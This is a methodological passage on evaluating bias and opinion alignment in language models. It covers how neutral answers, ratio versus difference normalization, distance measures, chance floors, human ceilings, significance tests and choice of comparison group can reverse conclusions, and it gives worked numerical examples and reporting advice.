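A neutral option can hide a real preference. Developers train models to avoid offensive statements, and "No preference" is the safe reply to a question about whose life matters more. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring any country when asked outright, even though its forced choices form a clear ranking. If a model gives 100% neutral answers, we can't tell whether it has no leaning or has learned not to state one.

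Some real decisions don't allow neutrality either. An assistant that ranks two equally qualified applicants for one job has to put one of them first, and a small but consistent leaning toward one group would decide every close case.

The regularity of the choices suggests that such leanings exist. If models broke ties at random, nobody could predict their answers about countries nine times out of ten. In the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues add that order effects don't make the data unsuitable, and that the important measure is how accurately the utilities predict choices after averaging. This is a good reply to the charge that the answers are noise, but a weaker one to Khan and colleagues, because a consistent way of breaking ties would also produce accurate predictions. The original study's checks on wording, language and option labels don't settle this either, because the model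 still had only two options.

Later tests by others confirm that models often take a neutral option when they have one. *Mind the Gap: How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models* (2026; unrelated to the study of Asian surveys with the same main title) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked about their values. They gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The study excluded these answers when it ranked the values, so each ranking describes only the cases in which a model took a side. Counting "Depends" as half a vote for each side would misrepresent it as indifference, when the model might have a strong preference once it knew more.

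Arctotherium's newer exchange rates for race and sex differ widely between groups in every model tested except Grok 4 Fast, which was roughly egalitarian. Because the method is similar, these results show that the pattern persists in later models but don't resolve the objection about neutral answers.

A more direct check is whether the utilities predict what a model does outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models chose the highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between utilities and behaviour, even though its forced-choice fits were very accurate. A model can therefore rank countries consistently in a questionnaire without acting on that ranking elsewhere.

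## How normalization changes the result

Two evaluators who agree on the comparison group can still reach opposite conclusions by rescaling the same raw results differently. One may take the ratio of two groups' scores while the other takes the difference, or one may count errors while the other counts successes. They may also use different measures of distance between sets of answers, or assume different worst and best possible scores.

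### Ratios and differences

Take two models that make more errors for group A than for group B:

| | Errors for A | Errors for B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 1% | 2.0 | 1 point |
| Model 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 10 points |

Model 1 is more biased by ratio, and model 2 is more biased by difference.

Researchers on health inequality have argued about this choice for a long time. Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, compare death rates from prostate cancer among Black and White men in the United States. Between 1990 and 2005 the difference fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, while the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. Fewer men in both groups were dying. The rate fell by 24 per 100,000 for Black men and 13 for White men, but as percentages the falls were 31% and 36%. So the gap shrank by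 26% as a difference and grew as a ratio. (Even the size of that growth depends on a normalization. Harper and colleagues put it at about 16% because they count only the part of the ratio above 1. The ratio itself rose by 9%.)

When an outcome gets worse for every group, the difference between groups can grow while the ratio falls. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among American men with little education and from 8.6% to 17.1% among those with more education. The difference grew from 5.2 to 7.0 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41.

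The prostate cancer pattern is likely in AI because error rates tend to fall from one generation of models to the next. If the worse-served group's error rate falls by more percentage points than the other group's but by a smaller percentage, a developer can correctly report that the absolute gap is closing, while a critic can correctly report that the relative gap is widening.

Readers often can't check whether relative and absolute measures agree, because most articles report only one of them. *Use of relative and absolute effect measures in reporting health inequalities* (King, Harper and Young, 2012) reviewed 344 articles from ten leading journals. Three quarters gave only relative measures such as ratios, 18% gave only absolute measures such as differences, and 7% gave both. Of the articles with only relative measures, 46% didn't include the underlying rates needed to calculate a difference.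 The choice of measure also affects how readers judge a trend. In the experiment in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, people who saw only the raw death rates tended to judge the trend by the difference. When the two measures pointed in opposite directions, adding a ratio changed people's judgments more often than adding a difference did.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) points out that differences understate inequality when errors are rare, which is a serious argument for ratios. Model 1's error rate is twice as high for group A as for group B, even though the gap is only one point. As an argument against ratios, Harper and colleagues imagine that the prostate cancer rates fall to 2.2 and 1.0 per 100,000. The ratio would be slightly higher than in 1990, although hardly anyone in either group would be dying of the disease. In the two-model example,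 for every 10,000 people in each group, group A suffers 100 more errors than group B with model 1 and 1,000 more with model 2. Someone deciding where to reduce harm first should probably start with model 2.

Common rules of thumb disagree in the same way. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows a research convention that treats a difference in selection rates below 10 percentage points as broadly acceptable. A hiring tool that selects 2% of one group and 1% of another meets this convention but fails the four-fifths rule, because 1% is half of 2%. A tool that selects 95% and 80% fails the 10-point convention but passes the four-fifths rule, because 80% is about 84% of 95%.

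### Errors and successes

Using success rates instead of error rates reverses which model is more biased by ratio. Model 1 succeeds for 98% of group A and 99% of group B, a ratio of 1.01. Model 2 succeeds for 70% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 1.14. Model 2 is now more biased by ratio as well as by difference.

Shannin and Brumback (2022), in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, show the same reversal with early COVID-19 data from Italy and Mexico:

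| | Ages 40–49 | Ages 60–69 |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate in Italy | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| Death rate in Mexico | 7.5% | 25.3% |
| Ratio of death rates | 8.33 | 2.39 |
| Ratio of survival rates | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.7 points |

Mexico's disadvantage is larger for the younger patients by the ratio of deaths, and larger for the older ones by the ratio of survivors. (The example ignores other differences between the countries, such as how many mild cases their tests found.)

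The difference and the odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of an error by the other's, don't depend on whether one counts errors or successes. The two measures can still disagree. The odds ratio is 2.02 for model 1 and 1.71 for model 2, so model 1 is more biased by the odds ratio but not by the difference.

Shannin and Brumback prove a useful result about when the choice doesn't matter. If the ratio of errors and the ratio of successes both make the same model more biased, so do the difference and the odds ratio. To see why, let r be the ratio of the two error rates and s the ratio of the two success rates, each with the larger rate on top. The odds ratio is then r × s, and the difference D satisfies

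1/D = 1 + 1/(r − 1) + 1/(s − 1).

For model 1, the right side is 1 + 1 + 98 = 100, so D is 0.01. For model 2, it is 1 + 2 + 7 = 10, so D is 0.1. Whenever r and s both go up, so do the odds ratio and D, and a reader with both ratios can check for this quickly. Shannin and Brumback calculate that all the measures they study agree five times out of six when four rates are drawn at random between 0 and 1. The rates of real models aren't random draws, so the measures may disagree more or less often in practice.

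In medical AI audits, too, the conclusion can depend on whether groups are compared by detected or missed cases. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that detects 75% of cases in a disadvantaged group and 90% in a privileged one. The ratio of detection rates is 0.83, which is within a margin of 0.80 to 1.25 based on the four-fifths rule. The ratio of miss rates is 25% to 10%, or 2.5, which is far outside that margin.

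The choice between comparing detection rates and comparing miss rates can determine whether an audit has enough data. Watson and colleagues declare two groups equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their rates lies entirely inside the margin. If a test detects 75% of cases in both groups, an audit using this criterion needs about 1,200 patients for an 80% chance of showing equivalent detection rates, but about 11,100 for equivalent miss rates. The margin allows detection rates from 60% to 94%, but miss rates only from 20% to 31%. With the 4,230 patients in a study of colorectal cancer, an auditor would very likely be able to declare detection rates equivalent but would have essentially no chance of declaring miss rates equivalent, although each rate is 100% minus the other.

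### Distances between sets of answers

To compare a model's opinions with a group's, an evaluator has to reduce two sets of answers to one distance. On a question with four ordered options, for example, the model might always answer 2, while everyone in group P answers 3. In group Q, 40% answer 2 and 60% answer 4.

| Distance from the model | P | Q | Nearer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 1.0 | 1.2 | P |
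| Total variation | 1.0 | 0.6 | Q |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1.0 | 0.63 | Q |
| Difference between the average answers | 1.0 | 1.2 | P |

Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match, regardless of how far they move. All of P's answers differ from the model's, but only 60% of Q's do. The Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence introduced earlier, also ignores the order of the options. Wasserstein distance measures how far the answers have to move, which is one step for all of P's answers and two steps for 60% of Q's.

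If the options have a real order, ignoring it throws away information. That is why *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance for agreement scales, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) uses it for numerical decisions such as prices and bids. Options such as religions or political parties have no order, so the Wasserstein result would depend on how the survey listed them. Total variation or Jensen–Shannon distance is better for these questions. Elle applies this rule to each question separately.

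Wasserstein distance also requires a length for each step between adjacent answer options, and nearly everyone makes the steps equal. If the options run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the model agrees, P disagrees, and most of Q strongly disagrees. The step from "agree" to "disagree" may well matter more than the step from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". If it is made more than one and a half times as long, the model is nearer to Q by Wasserstein distance too.

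Some distance measures are highly sensitive to rare answers. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports chi-square divergence alongside Jensen–Shannon. Chi-square divergence squares the gap on each option and divides the result by the share of people who chose that option. An 8-point excess therefore adds 25 times as much to the total when 2% of people chose the option as when 50% did. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, depends on the direction of comparison and can become infinite if one side gives zero probability to an option that the other side uses. In the example, the divergence between the model and Q is 1.32 in one direction and infinite in the other.

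Combining distances doesn't avoid the choice. Merzlyakova and colleagues average Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distance with equal weights, to balance sensitivity to order against overall similarity. With both distances on a scale from 0 to 1, P scores 0.67 and Q scores 0.51, so Q is nearer. P is nearer by 0.07 on Wasserstein distance, but Q is nearer by 0.37 on Jensen–Shannon distance, so Wasserstein distance would need about 85% of the weight to make P the nearer group.

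The divisor also matters. The method from Santurkar and colleagues, which *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also uses, divides the distance by the number of options minus one. The European survey study by Wightman and colleagues divides it by the number of options. Suppose a survey has one yes/no question and one question on a scale from 0 to 10. Person P disagrees with the model on the yes/no question and gives the same answer as the model on the scale question. Person Q agrees with the model on the yes/no question and is 7 steps away from it on the scale question.

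| Divisor | P's average | Q's average |
|---|---|---|
| Options minus one | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Options | 0.75 | 0.68 |

With the second divisor, total disagreement on a yes/no question still earns half a point, which is enough to put P ahead.

These reversals happen only when scores are close or groups have unusual distributions, and large effects often remain. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method for predicting national opinion on 28,763 combinations of a country and a question. Measured by Jensen–Shannon distance, the method's error was 13% to 25% lower than that of an earlier method. Their conclusions were the same with Wasserstein distance and with a mixture that uses Wasserstein distance only for ordered questions.

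Results for individual questions were less uniform in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026). The study had GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, predict the answers of 20 groups of Americans to 84 policy questions, both by playing one member of the group at a time and by writing down percentages for the whole group. Writing percentages came closer to the group's average answer in 1,222 of the 1,680 cases and closer to its distribution of answers, by Wasserstein distance, in 1,299, so the better method depended on the measure in at least 77 cases. The paper also compared the spread of the answers, which showed that the problem with playing individuals was that the model's answers varied far too little.

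### Chance floors

As the results from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed, random answers can earn a high alignment score with a divided group. A common remedy is to report how much of the possible improvement over random answers a model achieves:

(raw score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Here the floor is a random answerer's score and the ceiling is 1, a perfect match:

| | Group P | Group Q |
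|---|---|---|
| Model's raw score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Random answerer's score | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Improvement achieved | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Improvement possible | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Share achieved | 9% | 27% |

The model's answers are closer to P's, but a model could achieve most of that closeness without knowing anything about P. The raw score is useful for finding out which group's answers the model's answers resemble, while the share is better for finding out whether the model has learned anything about the group.

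*SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict people's answers, gives an even spread over the options a score of 0 and a perfect prediction a score of 100. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero, meaning their predictions were worse than an even spread. Without this normalization, the same predictions can look much better. For example, if an even spread is 0.30 away from people's answers, a model that closes 40% of that distance is 0.18 away, and its raw alignment score is 0.82.

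When the floor is close to the ceiling, normalization turns small differences in raw scores into large ones. With a floor of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, raw scores of 0.98 and 0.96 become +33% and −33%. A group whose answers are nearly evenly spread can therefore move from one end of a ranking to the other because of noise.

Benchmarks that combine several tasks use the same formula, often with other models' scores as the end points. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), zero is the score of a model the developers aim to match, and one is the score of a stronger model they treat as a target. The report warns that totals are comparable only if the reference scores are the same. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a suitable high reference score is harder to choose than a low one, and estimates both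 from resampled results.

If the end points are the best and worst scores in the pool, a newcomer can change the order of the other models. Let A score 60 and 80 on two tasks, B 70 and 65, and C 50 and 40:

| Pool | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| A, B, C and a model that scores 10 and 50 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Adding the new model widens the range of scores on the first task from 20 points to 60. B's normalized lead on that task shrinks from 0.5 to 0.17, and A moves ahead overall.

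### Human ceilings

Even a perfect model may be unable to score 1, because a survey only samples a group and people don't always repeat their own answers. Many evaluators therefore replace 1 as the maximum with a human ceiling, the score people get when the evaluator compares them with one another or with themselves.

Sample size and disagreement within the group both affect this ceiling. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* notes that a group with 15 respondents is a less stable target than one with 350. The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a yes/no question. A model that knew exactly what share of the whole group would say yes would get these alignment scores on average, because the sample differs from the group by chance:

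| Respondents | Group split 50/50 | Group split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 350 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Adjusting for a ceiling can reverse the change in ranking that the correction for chance produced. In the example with P and Q, suppose P's sample is so small that a perfect model would average only 0.82. The model then achieves 0.02 of a possible 0.04 above the floor, or 50%. If Q's ceiling is 0.98, the model achieves 0.08 of a possible 0.28, or 29%. P is ahead on the raw scores, Q is ahead after the floor is subtracted, and P is ahead again after the scores are adjusted for the ceilings.

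Published data show a similar reversal. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that people and models gave to the same material, once with detailed labels and once with broad ones. The first three rows give total variation distances, where lower is better:

| | Detailed labels | Broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels and people | 0.75 | 0.59 |
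| Combined models and people | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| People and other people | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Share of the way from random to human | 87% | 68% |

The models' labels match people's more closely when the labels are broad. Relative to how well people match each other, however, the models do better on detailed labels, because people disagree more about details. Jensen–Shannon divergence gives 88% and 71%, so the result here depends on the human ceiling and hardly at all on the choice of distance.

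Evaluators who use correlations usually estimate the ceiling by splitting the respondents into two halves. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) repeated this split 1,000 times. The two halves ranked the questions almost identically by average answer, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.35 for differences by ideology. One model's correlation with half of the respondents was 0.65 for average answers and 0.47 for differences by ideology, the second of which is higher than the human figure.

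That isn't evidence of superhuman insight. Both halves contain sampling noise, while a model's prediction contains none of that noise. If two halves correlate at r, a noise-free prediction can correlate with one of them at up to √r. That is 0.59 for ideology and 0.99 for average answers, so the model reaches 79% of the ceiling on ideology and 66% on average answers, the opposite of the order in the raw correlations. For the full sample, the study first estimates the reliability as 2r/(1 + r), the Spearman–Brown formula, and then takes the square root. With r = 0.35 this gives a ceiling of 0.72. (Both formulas are only approximate for rank correlations like these.)

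How good a correlation of 0.63 is depends on the ceiling, as Robbani points out in *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026). It reaches 90% of a ceiling of 0.70, but only 66% of a ceiling of 0.95. Robbani compares how demographic groups are arranged inside a language model with how they differ in surveys, and uses a ceiling that also allows for noise on the model's side:

ceiling = √(survey reliability × model reliability).

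*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) also corrects both sides. It puts the average ceiling from survey noise at 0.90, so about a fifth of the measured variation between societies is noise.

Correcting for a model's noise makes sense when the question is what the model has learned, apart from the inconsistency in its answers. But the correction also removes the penalty for inconsistency, and it can change the order of two models on the same group, which normalizing both with the same floor and ceiling can't do. If the survey's reliability is 0.99, a model with a correlation of 0.60 and a reliability of 0.95 reaches 62% of its ceiling. A less accurate model, with a correlation of 0.56 and a reliability of 0.72, reaches 66%, although a user who gets one answer at a time would still be better off with the first.

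When models simulate individual people, the ceiling on accuracy is usually how often those people give the same answer when asked again. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people, puts this consistency at 81.72%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that models imitating these people were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% of the human figure. This ratio doesn't account for the floor, which is the accuracy of guessing. If guessing were 60% accurate, the models would have covered only 54% of the distance from guessing to human consistency.

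The ceiling also varies with the test. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questions two weeks apart. They repeated 80% of their answers to a general social survey, 58% of their answers to a personality questionnaire and 53% of their choices in economic games. A simulation that got half of the answers right on each would score 63%, 86% and 94% when its accuracy is divided by these ceilings, so it would look best on the test where people are least consistent.

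A model can predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, so a score divided by human consistency can exceed 100%. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes/no question 70% of the time will repeat an earlier answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always predicts the usual answer is right 70% of the time, which gives it a normalized score of 121%.

### Hypothesis tests in place of distances

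*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* proposes not using raw distances, because the choice of distance is arbitrary and a distance alone doesn't show how large is too large. Evaluators use a baseline to judge whether a distance is too large, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a model counts as representative. For example, a distance of 0.15 between a model and Democrats would look small compared with a distance of 0.20 between Democrats and Republicans, but large compared with a distance of 0.05 between Democrats in two different regions.

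The proposed test asks whether the model's answers could plausibly come from the same distribution as the group's. For each question, it works like this:

1. Count how often people and the model chose each option, and compute a statistic that grows as the two sets of counts move apart.
2. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this many times.
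3. Take the share of random deals that gave a larger statistic than the real data. This is the p-value.
4. If it is below 0.05, reject the idea that the two distributions are the same.

The statistic is a version of chi-square. If n₁ people and n₂ model answers include Z_j and Z′_j choices of option j, and c_j is that option's share of all the answers together, it is

Σ_j [(Z_j − n₁c_j)²/(n₁c_j) + (Z′_j − n₂c_j)²/(n₂c_j)].

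The study applied the test to GPT-3.5-Turbo on 498 of the most divisive OpinionQA questions, telling the model which group to represent. For every group, the test rejected a match on at least 75% of the questions. A perfect imitation would fail about 5% by chance, so this is strong evidence that the model's answers differed from the groups'. A second test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, takes the order of the options into account and measures the largest gap between the model's and the group's cumulative answer distributions. It also found widespread mismatches, but the two tests gave different results on the least divisive questions, where the first rejected a match for about 35% of groups and the second for about 20%.

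The p-value also depends on the amount of data. If 55% of 1,000 people say yes and a model says yes half the time, 20 answers from the model give a p-value of about 0.66, while 10,000 answers give about 0.003. The evaluator can therefore change whether the model passes by choosing how many times to ask. A test is also less likely to detect the same mismatch in a small group than in a large one, so the model can look more representative of minorities just because the survey reached fewer of them. As Watson and colleagues stress, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

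A test is therefore a good way to avoid mistaking noise for misalignment, but it doesn't measure how large a mismatch is, and someone still has to decide how large it must be to matter.

### Is any normalization neutral?

Some rescaling only corrects a defect in the metric. Teo and Cheung (2021), in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, divide a bias score by its largest possible value because that value rises from 0.707 with two groups to 0.866 with four. Few people would defend comparing the uncorrected scores. Multiplying every model's score on one group by the same positive number is also harmless, since it can't change which model is ahead on that group.

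The other choices involve a judgment about what matters. Harper and colleagues argue that reporting only a ratio amounts to a strict egalitarian position, in which equality counts and the overall level of health doesn't. They find another such judgment in the choice between two indices of inequality. If four groups of equal size have smoking rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%, cutting either of the two highest rates by 10 points reduces the Index of Disparity, which averages the percentage gaps from the best group, by 11%. The Mean Log Deviation falls by 5% if the 40% rate is cut and by 16% if the 50% rate is cut, because it gives more weight to improvements in the worst-off group. Both indices are mathematically sound, but a policymaker who gives priority to the worst-off would want the Mean Log Deviation.

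One way to narrow the choice of measure is to require the same verdict whether one counts successes or errors. *Lost in Translation* (2013) points out that a change can't be proportional to both at once, so relative measures can rank populations differently depending on which is counted. *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality* shows that requiring agreement rules out most measures, and considers it too demanding to insist on the same measure for both. Even the measures that meet the requirement may conflict with each other, as the difference and the odds ratio do for models 1 and 2.

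Leaving scores unnormalized also affects the result, since raw alignment scores can give credit for random answers and raw averages give more weight to the tasks with the widest range of scores. The purpose of a comparison can justify one choice over another. Shannin and Brumback suggest using the difference to decide who should get a scarce vaccine first, because it shows where each dose prevents the most harm. *When the technical is also normative* warns that without a stated purpose, analysts may be tempted to present whichever index best supports the conclusion they prefer.

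## How to test and report dependence on the comparison group

Checking whether a conclusion depends on its comparison group also starts with a stated purpose. The evaluator runs a sensitivity analysis, keeping the models and their answers fixed while substituting each reasonable comparison group, to see whether the conclusion still holds. This takes little extra work for scores by social group, which need only subtraction, but it can require many more judgments for win rates.

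### The procedure

1. State the question. "Is the model biased?" is too vague to settle what to compare with. "Do its answers match group A's opinions better than those of the country's other large groups?" already narrows the list of candidates.
2. List the comparison groups that could answer the question, including averages of groups, and note why any obvious candidate is missing.
3. Choose the main comparison group before seeing any scores, and write down the reason. Some questions settle the choice. A test of a modified training method, for example, has to compare the new model with the existing one, a case that the decision tree from Don-Yehiya and colleagues treats as having a natural baseline.
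4. Compute the score for every group or, for win rates, the result of every pairing that the budget allows.
5. Recompute the conclusion under each alternative. The conclusion is the claim in the headline, such as which model favours A more, so a gap that only changes size may leave it standing.
6. Put a margin of error on each gap, calculated from paired data (explained below).

### Two models and four groups

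Suppose two models have these alignment scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The question is whether the models favour group A, and which does so more. A's lead over each possible reference is:

| Reference | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 2 minus model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| C | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
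| D | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Average of B, C and D | +0.017 | +0.027 | +0.010 |

Model 1 is closer to A than to B or D, but closer to C than to A, so its gap has a sign flip. The models also have a rank flip, because model 2 favours A more than model 1 does when the reference is B or C, but less when it is D.

An evaluator who had computed only the first row could write:

> Model 2 is twice as biased towards group A as model 1.

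One who had computed only the third could write that model 1 is four times as biased towards A as model 2. The arithmetic is right in both cases, and a reader of either sentence would have no way to know that the other was possible. An adequate report is longer:

> We asked whether each model matches group A's opinions better than those of the other groups. Before scoring, we chose B as the main reference because it is the largest group. A's lead over B is 0.03 for model 1 and 0.06 for model 2. A's lead is also larger for model 2 when C is the reference, but smaller when D is, so we do not conclude that model 2 favours A more in general. Model 1 matches C better than A, and it scores higher than model 2 for all four groups. The table gives every score and margin of error.

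The sentence about all four groups matters because none of the gaps contains that information. Someone in group A who wants a model that shares their opinions should pick model 1, which scores 0.74 against model 2's 0.70, even if model 2 shows more favouritism towards A.

It also helps to say how far the reference has to move before the conclusion changes. If the reference is a weighted average of B, C and D, with weights that add up to one, the difference between the two models' gaps is

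0.03w_B + 0.03w_C − 0.03w_D = 0.03(1 − 2w_D).

Model 2 therefore favours A more whenever D has less than half the weight. If the weights are based on population, the result reverses only if D has more people than B and C combined. This threshold is more informative than saying that the result holds for two references out of three, because that share would rise to three out of four if the evaluator split B into two similar subgroups.

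### Paired margins of error

Both scores in a gap come from the same questions. When a model gives an unusual answer, its score usually drops with every group, and much of that drop cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. An evaluator who calculates a separate margin of error for each score and combines them as if the scores were independent will overstate the uncertainty in the gap.

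Suppose there are 400 questions, each group's score has a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions, and the scores for any two groups have a correlation of 0.9. Treated as independent, two scores give a gap with a standard error of 0.014 and a 95% margin of about ±0.028. Subtracting question by question gives differences with a standard deviation of

√(0.20² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.089,

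so the standard error is 0.0045 and the margin about ±0.009. Model 1's gap of −0.02 against C looks like noise by the first calculation and is clear by the second.

Comparing the models requires a further step, subtracting model 1's gap from model 2's on each question. If the two gaps are unrelated from question to question, the margin of error is about ±0.012. The differences of +0.03 and −0.03 are then both well outside that margin, so chance is a poor explanation for the reversal.

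Pairing removes only the error that the two scores share. Groups A and B contain different respondents, so their sampling errors don't cancel. A bootstrap can cover both sources of error by resampling the questions, resampling the respondents separately within each group, and then recomputing every gap. If several questions come from one poll or deal with one topic, the bootstrap should resample them as a block.

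For win rates, the two results can be matched by prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use a sign test, which counts how often each model did better on the prompts where the two verdicts differ. A more elaborate option is a mixed model, a regression that can separate differences between test questions from differences between AI models. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST, the US standards institute, applied this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

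### What to report

| Item | Mistake it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score for every group or pairing, with sample sizes | Taking one gap for the whole pattern, or a small gap for good performance | A table |
| Full matrix of pairings, where affordable | Mistaking a quirk of one baseline for a difference between models | None for group scores; high for win rates |
| Reason for the main reference, and when the evaluator chose it | Picking the reference that gives the preferred result | A few sentences, and the freedom to change one's mind quietly |
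| Normalization formula, with any floor, ceiling or divisor | Comparing figures on different scales | One line |
| Handling of ties and neutral answers, with their number | A lead created by dropping them or splitting them | One more column |
| Pool of models and voters, with its date | Comparing scores from different pools | An archived list |
| Range of ranks, or share of references, under which the claim holds | Reading a result for one reference as a general one | Some computing, and a less tidy headline |

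Only the full matrix requires many more judgments. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, it took 11 times as many as a single baseline. An evaluator who can't afford that can still run three or four baselines of different strengths and check whether the ranking changes. If money is short, publishing the raw scores should come first, because readers can use them to try references the evaluator didn't think of.

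The comparison group's date matters because a comparison can become outdated even if the tested model doesn't change. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies have compared their new models with outdated scores from competitors, which makes the new models look better. They also mention reports of models scoring "above human average" that don't define how expert the humans were. Dating and describing the comparison group would expose both problems.

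A range of ranks is easy to compute from the matrix. In the earlier example with win rates of 55%, 60% and 65%, A and B would each have a range of 1–2, and C would rank 3. The rank spread on the Arena leaderboard (formerly LMArena) instead shows which ranks the confidence intervals allow with the current pool, so it doesn't cover a change of pool.

### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists have a systematic version of this check, called multiverse analysis, which Steegen et al. (2016) proposed in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They observed that researchers make many arbitrary decisions when they turn raw observations into a dataset. A multiverse analysis therefore runs the same statistical test on every dataset that a reasonable set of decisions could have produced.

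Their example is a pair of published studies, with 275 and 502 women, on whether fertility during the menstrual cycle affects religious and political attitudes. The original researchers reported that the effect on religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012 in the first study). To reach this result, they had to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the next period, who counts as single, and whom to exclude for irregular cycles or uncertain dates.

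Steegen et al. took alternatives for these decisions from the same research group's other papers where they could. The first study had 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, and 120 remained after they removed the inconsistent ones. Only seven of the 120 datasets (6%) gave a significant result, which is close to the 5% one would expect on average if there were no effect.

Results were more mixed in the second study, which had 210 datasets. The effect was significant in 42% of them for religiosity, 49% for social attitudes, 46% for voting preferences and 57% for donations. The useful output was a grid showing which decisions changed the result. For social attitudes, significance depended almost entirely on the classification of women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was significant when they were counted as single, but not when they were counted as being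 in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have removed that decision and cut the number of datasets from 210 to 70.

The same grid works for alignment scores. In the two-model example, an evaluator might combine each of the three single-group references with each of three normalizations: the difference between scores, the ratio of scores, and the ratio of their distances from a perfect score of 1. Model 2 favours A more in six of the nine cells, and D is the reference in the other three. The conclusion therefore depends on the reference but not on which of these normalizations the evaluator uses. With other scores, it could depend on the normalization but not the reference, as the earlier examples of ratios and differences showed.

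An alignment grid should also exclude inconsistent combinations, such as a Wasserstein distance for unordered answers. If the results in a grid depend strongly on the comparison group, this often means the question needs to be more specific. For example, if the question concerns people of working age and comparison group D consists of pensioners, D should be excluded regardless of the scores.

Multiverse analysis now has its own handbooks, such as the multidisciplinary guide *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), but it is still only as good as the list of alternatives. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) points out that researchers can selectively add or omit paths, and proposes asking a wider group of people to draw up the list. For a bias test, that group could include members of the social groups concerned, who may well know of a relevant comparison that the evaluator has missed.

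### Do documentation questions ask for the reference?

Dev and colleagues drew up a questionnaire for people who design bias measures, covering the motivation for the measure, its data and its metric. Several of the questions bear on the comparison group:

- How many groups does the measure cover, and what justifies dividing people that way?
- Does it consider important combinations of identities?
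- Does it use a stand-in for a group, such as popular names for gender, that could misidentify people?
- Does the metric need a null hypothesis or a normalization to be meaningful?
- Is the evaluation absolute or relative?
- How do its results correlate with those of other metrics for the same task?

(By an "absolute" evaluation they mean one score that sums up the inequalities between groups, and by a "relative" one a report of the inequalities between all of them. The range of several groups' scores is absolute in their sense, although it compares groups with one another.)

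None of the questions is specifically about which group is the reference. An evaluator would have to mention it when answering "How is the bias metric defined?", and might not think of it as part of the definition. The formula from Bommasani and Liang, by contrast, requires a reference to calculate a bias. They also found that their results were fairly robust to changes in the normalization and the distance measure.

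Dev and colleagues recommend revisiting the questionnaire answers from time to time. When they filled in the questionnaire for a bias measure from 2019, they found more relevant measures to compare it with than had existed at its release. They also warn that documentation doesn't make a measure valid and can make it look more valid than it is, and that too many questions may discourage people.

### Reporting standards of 2025 and 2026

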